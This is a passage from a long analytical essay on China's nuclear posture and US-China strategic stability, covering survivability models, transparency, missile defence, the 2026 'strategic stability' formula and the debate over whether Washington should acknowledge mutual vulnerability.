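China did none of these things in 2013. It normally kept its mobile missiles in garrisons or underground, where an enemy might destroy them or block the exits. A launcher also needed a convoy of support vehicles (six for the medium-range DF-21) and could fire only from sites its crew had surveyed in advance. At sea, *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (Wu 2011) judged the Type 094 missile submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow waters.

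Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, included such weaknesses in a simplified model of a nuclear exchange, simulating a first strike on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. The model assumes that China would move its mobile missiles to underground forward sites in a crisis, which gives the attacker several chances to detect them. Wu found that retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. China was especially exposed in 2000, before it had solid-fuel mobile missiles that could reach the United States, but even in 2010 it could not count on landing a single warhead.

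Wu concludes that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. According to an abstract of Wu's earlier seminar on the model, the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, China also put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. Both points favour a reading close to Lewis's. But Wu thinks a tiny chance of retaliation may not be enough to deter, and asks "how uncertain is enough?" The model also can't show what China's leaders wanted, because it measures only the capability they had. They may have been content with uncertain retaliation, or they may have wanted a more reliable capability and taken decades to build it.

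The build-up may have improved China's ability to retaliate by less than its size suggests. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after Israel attacked Iran's missile launchers in June 2025, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force in 2035. In the model, an American first strike with accurate nuclear warheads would destroy all of China's silos in 2025 and leave only two or three silo missiles in 2035. Even a much larger mobile force on high alert in the 2030s would be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. Thirty warheads could devastate American cities, but advocates of stronger missile defences hope to intercept an attack of about that size.

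These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that American sensors keep improving and that China waits for the attack to land. Mobile missiles survive if they aren't found, and most of the silo missiles might escape if China launched them on warning. The CSIS analysis also warns Washington against a strike to exploit its advantage, because it would use too many of the warheads needed to deter Russia.

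### New labels since the silos

After researchers revealed China's new silo fields in 2021, several American analysts stopped describing its posture as minimum deterrence. Kristensen and Korda wrote that year of a move to "medium deterrence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report to Congress, placed China "beyond a minimal deterrent" and on course to match the United States in the quality of its nuclear forces, though not necessarily in their number. Caitlin Talmadge, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, was more cautious in her testimony to the same commission (2021). She saw many of the changes as attempts to make the force survive an attack and create mutual vulnerability, and did not think they necessarily signalled a departure from no first use. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), asked whether China still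 held to its traditional, limited aim.

*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) examines four questions separately instead of giving China's posture a single label. Emma Cheng, writing for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that China still follows no first use in its doctrine and operations. Its leaders would probably consider abandoning that policy if they faced a threat to their existence, and they probably do not seek parity with the United States. But China is probably adopting a form of launch on warning, and is probably considering more tactical nuclear weapons, both to deter American ones and to give itself more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

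This mixture does not fully fit any of the older interpretations. China's strategy is still mainly retaliatory, but it has acquired or is considering much of what was on Johnston's 1990s list. Early-warning satellites could protect a second strike or support a limited nuclear war, as could tactical weapons if China intends them only as a reply to American ones.

Like every reading based on Chinese texts, Cheng's is also limited because military textbooks do not necessarily reflect what the leaders think, and it is unclear how much experts still influence decisions under Xi. One change in the texts does point towards a larger force. Cheng reports that American analysts found that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* dropped the 2017 edition's references to limits on China's nuclear forces.

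Another reason for caution in classifying China's posture is that its force is still unfinished. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has produced only about half of the warheads it will assign to its new silo-based DF-31B missiles.

### Where China would stop, and what it could discuss

Minimum deterrence no longer describes China's posture. Under such a posture, China could stop at a few dozen weapons and pay little attention to American interceptors, and negotiators could expect Beijing to tolerate a low ceiling. China's arsenal grew past a few dozen weapons long ago, so a ceiling based on minimum deterrence would now require it to give up most of its warheads.

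If China wants assured retaliation, how far it expands its arsenal depends on what the United States builds. Talks would have to cover American missile defences and precision weapons as well as Chinese missiles, and the two sides could agree on unequal numbers. Chinese writers call such an arrangement "asymmetric strategic stability", which CNA explains as mutual vulnerability between sides of unequal strength. Washington would have to decide whether it could accept that vulnerability. Glaser and Fetter (2016) wrote that the key nuclear question facing the United States was whether to preserve damage limitation against China or accept greater vulnerability, and noted that the 2010 review of American nuclear policy had not clearly answered it.

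Misjudging China's posture in either direction would be dangerous. If China wants only assured retaliation but Washington prepares for a China that plans to fight a nuclear war, new American defences will give Beijing a reason to build more missiles, which will seem to confirm the American fear. If China is preparing to fight a limited nuclear war, an American promise to accept mutual vulnerability might reassure Beijing that it could use force in Asia without risking an attack on its homeland.

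If China wanted limited deterrence, the types of weapons it had would matter more than the total number. A ceiling on warheads would do little to address the danger, since fifty low-yield warheads on regional missiles might affect a war over Taiwan more than five hundred in distant silos. Negotiators would have to deal with missiles such as the DF-26, whose nuclear and conventional versions are hard to tell apart. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that about a third of DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission.

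## The Chinese case against Western stability concepts

If Washington and Beijing agreed to unequal numbers of nuclear weapons, they would also need to agree on why the inequality was stable. Most Chinese nuclear specialists broadly accept the American theory of stability and could use it to explain why. But they complain that the United States applies the theory selectively, treating Chinese missiles as destabilising and its own interceptors as harmless. Li Bin makes much of this argument in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*.

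### A balance based on present forces

Li concludes that the main challenge to stability between the two countries has been the gap between their arsenals, because a very small force may not survive a first strike. Li therefore sees China's build-up as stabilising. Li thinks some American experts worry about it because they are used to nuclear superiority over China and do not consider it in terms of strategic stability.

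Anyone who treats today's nuclear balance as stable will blame the weaker country for upsetting it. If both countries froze their arsenals now, the United States would keep more than eight times as many warheads as China. If both then cut their arsenals by half, the ratio would stay the same, but China might lose its ability to retaliate, while the United States would be in no danger of losing its own.

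Some American proposals do start from current force levels. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* proposes that Washington and Moscow maintain their restraints and resume talks on reductions, partly to gain leverage to press China to freeze its strategic launchers at the current number. A launcher freeze would restrict China less than a warhead freeze, because China could continue filling its new silos.

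Chinese authors propose a different standard, in which unequal forces are stable as long as the stronger side does nothing to undermine the weaker side's ability to retaliate. If the stronger side undermines that ability, the weaker side has to build more weapons, and an arms race follows. CNA surveyed about four dozen Chinese texts, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found no author who wanted China to match the overall American nuclear capability. Most authors considered China a "medium" nuclear power that did not need parity.

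The Chinese argument applies the theory fairly, but it leaves the weaker side's obligations vague. Chinese scholars disagree about how large an arsenal China needs, so an American negotiator could accept the principle and still not know what limit on its size to propose in a treaty.

### What secrecy protects

Li explains why China disagreed with Western governments, which usually present transparency as good for everyone. For a long time after China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, its arsenal was too small for China to be confident that it would survive an attack. China relied on "quantitative ambiguity", which meant not saying how many weapons it had, so that no enemy could be sure of destroying them all.

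Equal disclosure is riskier for a country with a small arsenal than for one with hundreds of missiles on hidden submarines, which can publish its total at little risk. If an attacker has found 20 of a country's missiles and the country has truthfully announced that it owns 20, the attacker knows that a successful strike would leave nothing to fire back. If the country has never published a total, the attacker can't rule out another five hidden in a tunnel.

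China has sometimes been more open. Li recalls that in the early 1990s China invited American nuclear scientists to its weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would host Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site in return, but later refused. Li writes that this left Chinese organisers constantly worried that Washington would block reciprocal visits again. This helps explain their distrust, though a laboratory tour reveals much less than a missile count would about whether a force can survive.

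The case for secrecy is weaker than it was. Li acknowledges that quantitative ambiguity stopped being enough as American detection improved, which is why China developed mobile missiles and submarines. The most important secret about those weapons is their location, which China could protect while publishing a total. Keeping the total secret still has some value, because an attacker who knew it would know how many weapons to look for.

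Secrecy also has a drawback for China. American planners who do not know how many missiles China will have are likely to prepare for a high number, and they may ask for the interceptors that Beijing fears. Uncertainty about several hundred missiles is more alarming to Washington than uncertainty about five was when China had a few dozen.

### Weapons outside the treaties

Chinese specialists worry most about American missile defence, since a small number of interceptors might stop the few Chinese warheads left after a first strike. Li traces the concern to the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, President Reagan's plan for defences that included weapons in space. The plan prompted China's long diplomatic campaign against putting weapons there. Li also objects to American efforts to track Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific and to develop satellites that could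 follow mobile missiles on land.

Accurate conventional weapons add to the problem because an attacker might use them to destroy nuclear missiles without crossing the nuclear threshold. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, wrote in 2013 that Chinese experts saw both missile defences and long-range conventional strike weapons as challenges to no first use. A government that promises to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack has to be confident that it could still retaliate. Wu Riqiang's finding that China in 2010 could not count on landing even one warhead makes this concern easier to understand.

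Traditional arms control does little to address China's concern about missile defense. New START limited American and Russian strategic warheads and launchers but did not limit missile interceptors. If China signed a similar treaty, it would limit its means of retaliation while the United States remained free to improve its ability to defeat that retaliation. This is probably the best Chinese argument against a simple warhead limit, and it relies entirely on American stability theory.

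Li complains that Washington answered such concerns only by insisting that its homeland defences were defensive and not directed at China. Li cites Guo Xiaobing, a specialist at a Chinese state-backed institute, who argues that Golden Dome is the first American strategic missile defence publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Many Chinese specialists think the United States contradicts itself by building such a system while asking for talks on strategic stability. Li's explanation is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour stability but cannot stop their leaders from buying weapons that undermine it. The Chinese scholars at those meetings could be in a similar position, since they do not decide how many silos China builds.

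Chinese writers are not consistent about these technologies either. According to CNA, they state or imply that China could restore the balance with measures that include a larger missile defence, and space and cyber capabilities to undermine the American deterrent. Some of these might support a pre-emptive attack. China's versions could not currently disarm the United States, but they could make a crisis more dangerous in the same ways that Chinese authors say American programmes do.

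### Stability with first use still allowed

China argues in its official papers that a mutual no-first-use pledge would reduce strategic risks. This position implies a deeper objection to the American approach, which tries to make a first strike unattractive but still allows governments to threaten one. China built nuclear weapons to resist such threats. If the United States could threaten nuclear use to win a conventional war in Asia, Chinese leaders would see little point in calling the relationship stable just because both countries' submarines could survive a first strike.

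The two approaches are partly complementary, because a pledge that both sides fully believed would remove the reciprocal fear Schelling described. But neither side could verify such a pledge, and hostile governments are unlikely to stake their survival on an unverified promise.

Chinese writings do not really treat the no-first-use promise as a substitute for survivable weapons. Chinese writers surveyed by CNA say mutual vulnerability allows China to keep the policy. A small but persistent group questions whether the policy will still be enough if new technology weakens China's ability to retaliate.

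### Deep cuts before China joins

China has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals must reduce them drastically before it joins multilateral disarmament talks. In June 1982 Foreign Minister Huang Hua proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear powers would join in.

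The condition that the large arsenals shrink first follows from the Chinese objection to present forces. If they did, China could accept a limit without making its inferiority permanent. Similar ceilings for all parties would also be easier to agree on, and with them China's leaders would not have to explain to the public why their country had accepted less.

Washington and Moscow have since cut their arsenals by well over half, though they have continued to modernise them. China did not join in these cuts, and it now calls in its official papers for drastic reductions without giving a figure. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would join talks with the United States and Russia the next day if Washington reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that this would not happen.

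The large remaining gap gives Beijing a reasonable argument for further American and Russian cuts, but a less convincing one for avoiding all limits in the meantime. Without a figure for how deep the cuts must be, China can always judge them insufficient, and Washington cannot know what it would get for making them. The condition also gives American leaders little reason to cut while China's arsenal is growing.

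### Stability as the state of the whole relationship

The arguments so far use the narrow meaning of strategic stability, which Li calls "reductionist". Li contrasts it with a "holistic" school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, that treats nuclear weapons as only one of many influences on stability between countries. This school has more influence among Chinese diplomats and international relations scholars than the technical specialists do. Its members think it is a mistake to discuss nuclear weapons in isolation, which may be why Chinese participants often raise general political subjects in nuclear dialogues.

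Under the broad meaning of strategic stability, a warhead limit could not stabilise a relationship in which one country supported the other's enemies or tried to keep it in an inferior position. This is a serious point because wars usually begin over political disputes. But the broad meaning also makes nuclear talks vulnerable to every other dispute. In July 2024, China cited American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for ending bilateral talks on nuclear risk (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Americans who think such talks are most useful when relations are bad would see this as the wrong time to stop them.

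### The phrase of 2026

The latest example of the broad meaning is "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", though Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used part of the phrase first. In February 2026, according to BSS's *Rubio says US, China at 'strategic stability' ahead of Trump trip* (2026), he said that relations had reached "a sort of strategic stability", referring to both countries' wish to avoid an all-out trade war.

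Xi introduced the longer phrase in Beijing on 14 May. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained China's understanding of it the next day in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said cooperation should be the "mainstay" of the relationship, competition should stay within limits, differences should be manageable, and both countries should be able to expect peace. His "bottom line" was that both must respect each other's core interests and political systems and abide by three joint communiqués, agreed between 1972 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan. The only nuclear issue in the briefing was Iran's, although Trump told reporters that day that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi.

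The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) mentions strategic stability in one sentence, which reports that the two presidents agreed on the need for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". The document does not define any of these terms or mention Taiwan. Most of it concerns trade, including two new boards for trade and investment and a Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. Liu concludes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that Washington emphasised transactions while Beijing emphasised status and rules of conduct.

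Critics think Washington accepted more than it realised. The German Marshall Fund commentary *Beijing Wrote the Script* describes the phrase as a *tifa*, a fixed formula the Communist Party uses to set policy. It argues the White House probably took it for harmless diplomatic language to accompany a trade deal. Beijing could then portray American arms sales to Taiwan, or anything else it disliked, as violations of an understanding the president had endorsed.

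*Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"*, a reply published in the newsletter Pekingnology, argues that both sides negotiated the wording. It cites Rubio's earlier remark and the terms "fairness and reciprocity", which are familiar American demands and had not appeared in China's public accounts. It suggests that Beijing wanted the word "constructive" because "strategic stability" alone recalled the Cold War.

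The reply is persuasive about how the phrase came about, but by September Beijing was giving the American additions its own meaning. After Xi visited Washington that month, the official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) based the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang then defined all three words, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Respect covered, among other things, each country's territorial integrity and core interests. Fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity meant that neither country stood above the other. These definitions are close to the Chinese objections to American nuclear superiority, although Wang was speaking about the relationship as a whole.

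Xi had wanted the word "respect" for more than a decade. Yew (2026), in *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted*, explains that the Obama administration was wary of an earlier Chinese formula because "mutual respect" might oblige it to defer to Beijing on Taiwan. The White House kept to its own two terms, "fair" and "reciprocal", in the title of its September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

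It is harder to show that the phrase has changed American policy. In May, Trump was already holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth $12 billion to $14 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Rubio insisted that policy on Taiwan had not changed. *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?* (Yu, 2026) reports that some Chinese observers nevertheless saw the May summit as a sign that Washington had begun to treat China as an equal.

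The phrase has done little for strategic stability in the narrow sense. China's list of eight September outcomes includes a new AI dialogue but nothing about either country's nuclear weapons. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could make war less likely without requiring either government to settle what "strategic stability" means.

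### Which objections would survive parity?

If China had as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and they were equally likely to survive an attack, a freeze would preserve equality instead of American superiority. China would also be one of the countries with the largest arsenals, which China says should make the first deep cuts.

The argument against transparency would also be much weaker. A country with thousands of warheads does not need to hide how many it has to protect them, although it would still want to conceal where its mobile missiles and submarines were. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of each other's forces once they had large and roughly equal arsenals. If weakness is the main reason for Chinese secrecy, Beijing should become more willing to publish figures as its arsenal grows.

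If China reached nuclear parity with the United States, its objection to missile defence would weaken but not disappear. A few dozen interceptors would matter little against thousands of warheads, but a much larger system could still threaten whatever survived a first strike. The Soviet Union objected to Reagan's defence plan even though it had a huge arsenal. China could still reasonably ask for limits on missile defences and on conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces.

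The argument against first use depends on conventional strength rather than the number of warheads, because a country that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to keep a nuclear threat available. Russia dropped its own no-first-use pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline. As China's conventional forces in Asia grow stronger, a mutual pledge would become more attractive to Beijing and harder for Washington to accept, since Washington uses the threat of first use to protect its allies.

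Nuclear parity would change the broad meaning of stability even less. China would still claim Taiwan and still want the United States to respect its core interests. It might be more willing to discuss warhead numbers, but it could still suspend talks over U.S. arms sales to Taiwan.

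## The American case: openness, official talks and the refusal to accept vulnerability

American officials have answered Chinese complaints by asking Beijing to explain how large its arsenal will become and to have its officials and officers discuss nuclear weapons directly with the United States. They have not said that the United States accepts mutual vulnerability with China, which is the assurance Beijing most wanted in return.

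### Why Washington asks for openness and official talks

Brad Roberts described the worry about China's arsenal in Pacific Forum's *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), a collection of essays by American, allied and Chinese specialists. Xi Jinping had announced faster work on an "advanced strategic deterrent" without saying how large it would be. Roberts thought that even China's leaders might not know its final size.

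American planners have to choose their forces before they know how large China's arsenal will be, because a new submarine or missile can take a decade or more to develop. Suppose they must choose a force for 2036 and think China might then have anywhere from 700 to 1,500 warheads. If they plan for 700 and China builds 1,500, they will need years to catch up. Most planners would rather plan for 1,500, even though they will have wasted money and alarmed Beijing if China stops at 700.

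Russia makes the problem harder. Masashi Murano, a Japanese defence analyst, noted in the Pacific Forum collection that New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, when China had about 200 warheads. If China reached 1,000, the United States would have 1,550 to deter two countries with 2,550. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts China's whole stockpile but only part of the American one. A country can also retaliate against two rivals without matching both. Much of the pressure to build comes instead from damage limitation, which requires more weapons because the aim is to destroy both rivals' missiles before launch.

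Washington has also concluded that it can no longer negotiate only with Moscow. Rubio argued in 2026 that future arms control must include more countries and allow verification, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore.

American officials give little weight to China's no-first-use pledge because nobody can verify it. Zhao finds that American strategists expect Beijing to threaten escalation if it were losing a conventional war, as any other nuclear power would. The pledge may also make China more secretive. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese officer, has written that the pledge requires "technical opacity" about China's forces and doctrine.

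China's regional missiles add to the doubt. *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017) describes a workshop at which a Chinese participant ruled out nuclear use in East Asia, citing China's promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that don't have them. That left the American and Japanese specialists wondering what China's shorter-range nuclear missiles were for. They may be meant for Guam, an American territory within their range, but Beijing has not said so.

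Supporters of official talks argue for them because leaders would have little time in a crisis. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, warned in August 2026 that one side could misread a military move as preparation for an all-out attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. A scholar who had met Chinese colleagues at a workshop would not be able to tell the president whether missile launchers leaving their garrisons were on exercise. A Chinese officer might be able to, but the Americans would be more likely to believe one they had dealt with before. Perkovich adds that Chinese diplomats tend to be cut off from military policy, so Washington should put its questions to the PLA and Xi's staff.

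Beijing turned down repeated American invitations to official nuclear dialogue. From 2017, Washington stopped waiting and concentrated on strengthening deterrence, according to Pacific Forum's *Next Steps for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (2022). But the invitations had offered China little. Perkovich points out that the United States never showed interest in anything like parity or in significant limits on missile defence. Perkovich also doubts that the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty would vote for one that did not favour the United States.

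### The question of vulnerability

Chinese specialists told Americans for years that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would open the way to official talks and more transparency. A government could acknowledge mutual vulnerability as a fact without accepting it as policy, and could still try to escape it.

In unofficial talks, Americans explained that their government tacitly accepted vulnerability to Chinese nuclear retaliation but would not commit itself to that position, partly because of its allies and partly because it wanted to see how China behaved. Administrations since 2001 have also said that their homeland missile defences were aimed at North Korea and Iran, not China.

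The United States never gave Moscow a plain answer on mutual vulnerability either. Heather Williams, a nuclear historian and policy scholar, described two examples in the Pacific Forum collection. In 1972 President Nixon removed a promise not to use nuclear weapons from a joint statement with the Soviet Union because of how American allies would react. In 1985 President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. Hours before signing, Reagan told Gorbachev that their mutual vulnerability was "uncivilized" and that they should try to escape it.

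But Washington and Moscow had also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, which kept their defences too small to stop a large attack. The treaty had much of the practical effect of acknowledging mutual vulnerability. After the United States withdrew in 2002, China had neither an American acknowledgement of vulnerability nor a treaty limiting American missile defences.

### From the 2010 review to Golden Dome

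American governments usually set out their nuclear policy in a nuclear posture review. The Obama administration said in its 2010 review that it would promote "strategic stability" with China, but Schoff and Li note that it did not define the term.

The first Trump administration wrote in 2018 that it did not want to regard China or Russia as an adversary, and called for "strategic dialogues" with both. But it described the prospects for further arms reductions as "extremely challenging", as The Japan Times (2018) reported. It also decided to put lower-yield warheads on some submarine missiles and to develop a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Russia was the main reason for these decisions, but China was also an important one.

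By 2022 the Biden administration expected that the United States would face "two major nuclear powers" for the first time by the 2030s, according to The Japan Times (2022). The administration set a goal of eventually declaring that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter or answer nuclear attack, but for the time being it kept the option of using them first in extreme circumstances, as the Trump administration had. None of the three reviews settled whether the United States accepted mutual vulnerability with China.

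The second Trump administration has replaced the formal posture review with a "nuclear strategy review", led by Colby, which the Pentagon does not plan to publish. Colby previewed it at a conference in Omaha on 5 August 2026, calling for limited nuclear options that a president might rationally use in a regional war. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, takes this to mean more types of tactical weapon. Liang also thinks Colby "came close" to recognising mutual vulnerability when he said that neither country will be able to "absolutely dominate", since both have nuclear weapons.

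Colby's case for limited options depends on American vulnerability. If China can destroy American cities, a president is unlikely to order a massive strike over Taiwan, and Beijing knows it. A threat to use a few small weapons might be easier to believe. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites NBC News reporting that Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, though not necessarily to drop it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), infers that Washington will not try, for now, to keep damage limitation capabilities ahead of Russia and China simultaneously, but it may still want them against either one.

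Beijing could welcome less emphasis on damage limitation and still dislike the rest of the plan. Admiral Richard Correll, head of Strategic Command, says that more regional weapons would discourage adversaries from using theirs. But he and Colby left American policy on first use unchanged. Liang also recalls that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry.

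Tong Zhao's essay in the Pacific Forum collection helps explain how China might respond to new American options. A force that can survive an attack may deter a massive strike but leave its owner with no good way to respond to a small one. New American options would therefore strengthen the case of Chinese strategists who favour limited deterrence.

Golden Dome is harder to reconcile with Colby's remark because it openly aims to stop attacks by peer rivals. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that twelve contractors developing space-based interceptors had passed a first ground test, with flight tests due in 2027 and 2028. Most of the $17.5 billion the Pentagon wanted for the next year depended on a spending bill that Congress might not pass. Chinese planners cannot know how well such a system would work, so they have the same reason to assume the worst as Americans looking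 at China's silos.

### The argument over acknowledgement

Perkovich argues that the United States should acknowledge vulnerability because it is real. Both countries can afford enough weapons to overwhelm any defence, and a policy that ignores this encourages reckless risks and wasted spending. Acknowledging vulnerability would give the two governments a basis for limiting their arms race and push America's allies to invest in conventional defence. It would also test China's willingness to talk. If Beijing still refused after Washington had removed China's main grievance, other countries would find the refusal harder to excuse.

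Roberts agrees, noting that even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave China other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Roberts adds that acknowledging vulnerability would help crisis stability, since Chinese leaders who were less afraid of being disarmed would feel less pressure to fire first. Roberts still wants the United States to compete with China, but for a force "second to none" rather than supremacy.

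Matthew Costlow, an American defence analyst, argued against acknowledging vulnerability to China in the same Pacific Forum collection. He objects that nobody has defined what vulnerability would mean. China might be satisfied if ten warheads could reach American cities, or it might need a hundred, and it might insist that they be able to arrive even after an American first strike. In that last case, Chinese diplomats could say that American missiles, as well as interceptors, violated the understanding. Costlow also expects voters to react badly to any politician who concedes that the country is vulnerable to China ("the attack ads write themselves") and Congress to respond by funding the programmes at risk.

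Costlow doubts that acknowledging vulnerability to China would slow its build-up. Washington has refused to do so since 1964, yet China's arsenal grew slowly until a few years ago. This is good evidence that the refusal alone did not cause the build-up, but the refusal may have begun to matter more as American sensors and interceptors improved and relations worsened.

Some supporters of acknowledging vulnerability expect little from it, which is a bigger problem for their case. Roberts thinks it would reassure Beijing much less than it once would have. Zhao thinks it would ease some Chinese fears, but that many Chinese experts now believe China will earn American respect only by becoming more powerful, whatever Washington's nuclear policy.

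Some Americans want to reject mutual vulnerability outright. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the idea cannot apply to three nuclear peers, because any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. To do this to the United States, Russia and China would have to find American submarines at sea and trust each other enough to attack together. Peters's argument is a stronger case for protecting American forces than for trying to escape vulnerability.

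### The view from Japan

Japan depends on extended deterrence, and many of its specialists fear the stability-instability paradox, in which China may feel freer to start a small conventional war if neither it nor the United States dares to start a nuclear one. Murano explains that this matters more in Asia now than during the Cold War, when the United States had the stronger conventional forces there and needed nuclear weapons mainly to deter Soviet nuclear use. China now has the advantage in regional missiles, and by 2022 its coast guard was more than twice the size of Japan's. Chinese ships regularly operate around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

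Some of the Japanese specialists whom Schoff and Li brought together accepted that some American vulnerability might be unavoidable, but worried about a level that would thoroughly deter the United States from using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Murano also fears that Washington might limit its missile defences to satisfy China and so become more exposed to North Korea, which would make its promise to defend Japan less believable. Colby's regional options address part of this concern, since Murano complained in 2022 that the United States had too few such options.

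Another Japanese specialist, Sugio Takahashi, cites the 1970s as a warning. After Washington accepted vulnerability through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union built up its forces, invaded Afghanistan and deployed missiles that frightened Western Europe. This sequence does not prove that the treaty caused the Soviet actions. Roberts replies that China is likely to become more assertive whether or not the United States makes a statement, and Murano predicts the same. Both want Washington to consult Tokyo closely, and Murano wants this to happen before Washington raises the subject with Beijing.

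Australia might be easier to persuade. Rod Lyon, an Australian strategist, thinks its government could support an acknowledgement of vulnerability tied to Chinese restraint, but not one that seemed to reward China for multiplying its warheads.

### The Chinese reply

Chinese specialists see the American position as evidence of hostile intent. Washington asks China to reveal its forces but will not promise to leave them able to retaliate. The specialists conclude that the United States wants "absolute security", meaning that it can threaten others with nuclear weapons without being threatened in return. Fu Cong, the arms control official, said that no country should use arms control to increase its own security "at the expense of the security of others".

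The American refusal to acknowledge vulnerability does not by itself prove that Washington wants to disarm China. A president could refuse in order to reassure Japan or avoid a fight in Congress. But the Chinese suspicion has a real basis. Costlow describes damage limitation as a core role of American nuclear weapons, with long support from both parties, and he objects to acknowledgement partly because it might restrict that role. The United States cannot expect Beijing to help count China's missiles if it wants to keep the option of destroying them.

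China has made it harder for the United States to grant its request to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. Zhao finds that Chinese experts have no shared idea of what mutual vulnerability would require in practice. Washington needs talks to learn what it would be agreeing to, but Beijing has wanted the acknowledgement first.

Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, suggests in the Pacific Forum collection that Washington offer to consider acknowledging vulnerability within official talks, as part of a package of steps to reduce nuclear risks. Perkovich doubts that China would make concessions in return for a statement of fact, and would have Washington make the statement now, without asking for anything in return, as a test. Roberts recalls that Beijing read the Obama administration's attempts at reassurance as signs of retreat, and worries that the next president might abandon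 such a declaration. He would rather let an understanding emerge from long, high-level talks, which Beijing would first have to join.

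## Power asymmetry, strategic culture or politics: rival explanations of the failure

Scholars offer three main explanations for Beijing's reluctance to join official nuclear talks or accept limits. Some think China has been too weak, since a country with few weapons has good reason to hide them and refuse limits on their number. Others believe that Chinese leaders and experts think differently about what nuclear weapons are for. A third group argues that nuclear talks depend on the wider relationship with Washington and on what a few top Communist Party leaders want from it.

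These explanations lead to different advice. If China's weakness is the obstacle, Washington may find a stronger China easier to negotiate with. If the two sides misunderstand each other's ideas, specialists could make progress by explaining them. Neither a stronger China nor better explanations would help much if Xi Jinping wants political concessions first.

### Power asymmetry

Chinese objections to disclosure and equal freezes rest on the idea that the same rule can harm a weak nuclear state more than a strong one. In *Dragon in the Room*, Haynes (2018) found this reasoning in reports of unofficial US–China dialogues and in Chinese state media. Before disclosing their forces, Chinese leaders wanted to be confident that Washington would not use the information to plan a pre-emptive strike.

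Haynes also found that many Chinese experts distrusted numerical limits, because Washington and Moscow could improve their remaining weapons while cutting the total. For example, a country that needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo can threaten 300 silos with 600 warheads. If it makes its missiles accurate enough to need only one warhead per silo, it can threaten the same 300 silos with 300 warheads.

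This explanation is attractive because it assumes nothing unusual about China. Any government in the same position might refuse the same terms. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Rust (2025) argues that Beijing rejects one-sided terms, not arms control itself. Rust put China's deployed warheads at 24, far below the New START limit. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) on China's latest arms control white paper concludes that Beijing cares more about evening up its deterrence relationship with Washington than about arms control.

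China's weakness explains its refusal of limits better than its reluctance to accept safety measures that would reveal little, such as a day's notice of a missile test, which tells an enemy little about where the other missiles are. Not all weaker nuclear states behave like China. Haynes notes that over two decades Britain cut its nuclear force by half and France by a third, although both had far fewer weapons than Russia. But both are American allies and had no need to fear an American first strike, so weakness may matter most when the stronger country is a likely enemy.

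### Strategic culture

Li Bin made the fullest case for the cultural explanation in the introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a Carnegie Endowment volume with chapters by nine Chinese experts. Li argued that resources and security only partly explained China's unusual nuclear policy, because each country had also developed its own nuclear philosophy. If China thought like other countries and had merely lacked money, it would build as many weapons as the United States and Russia once it became richer.

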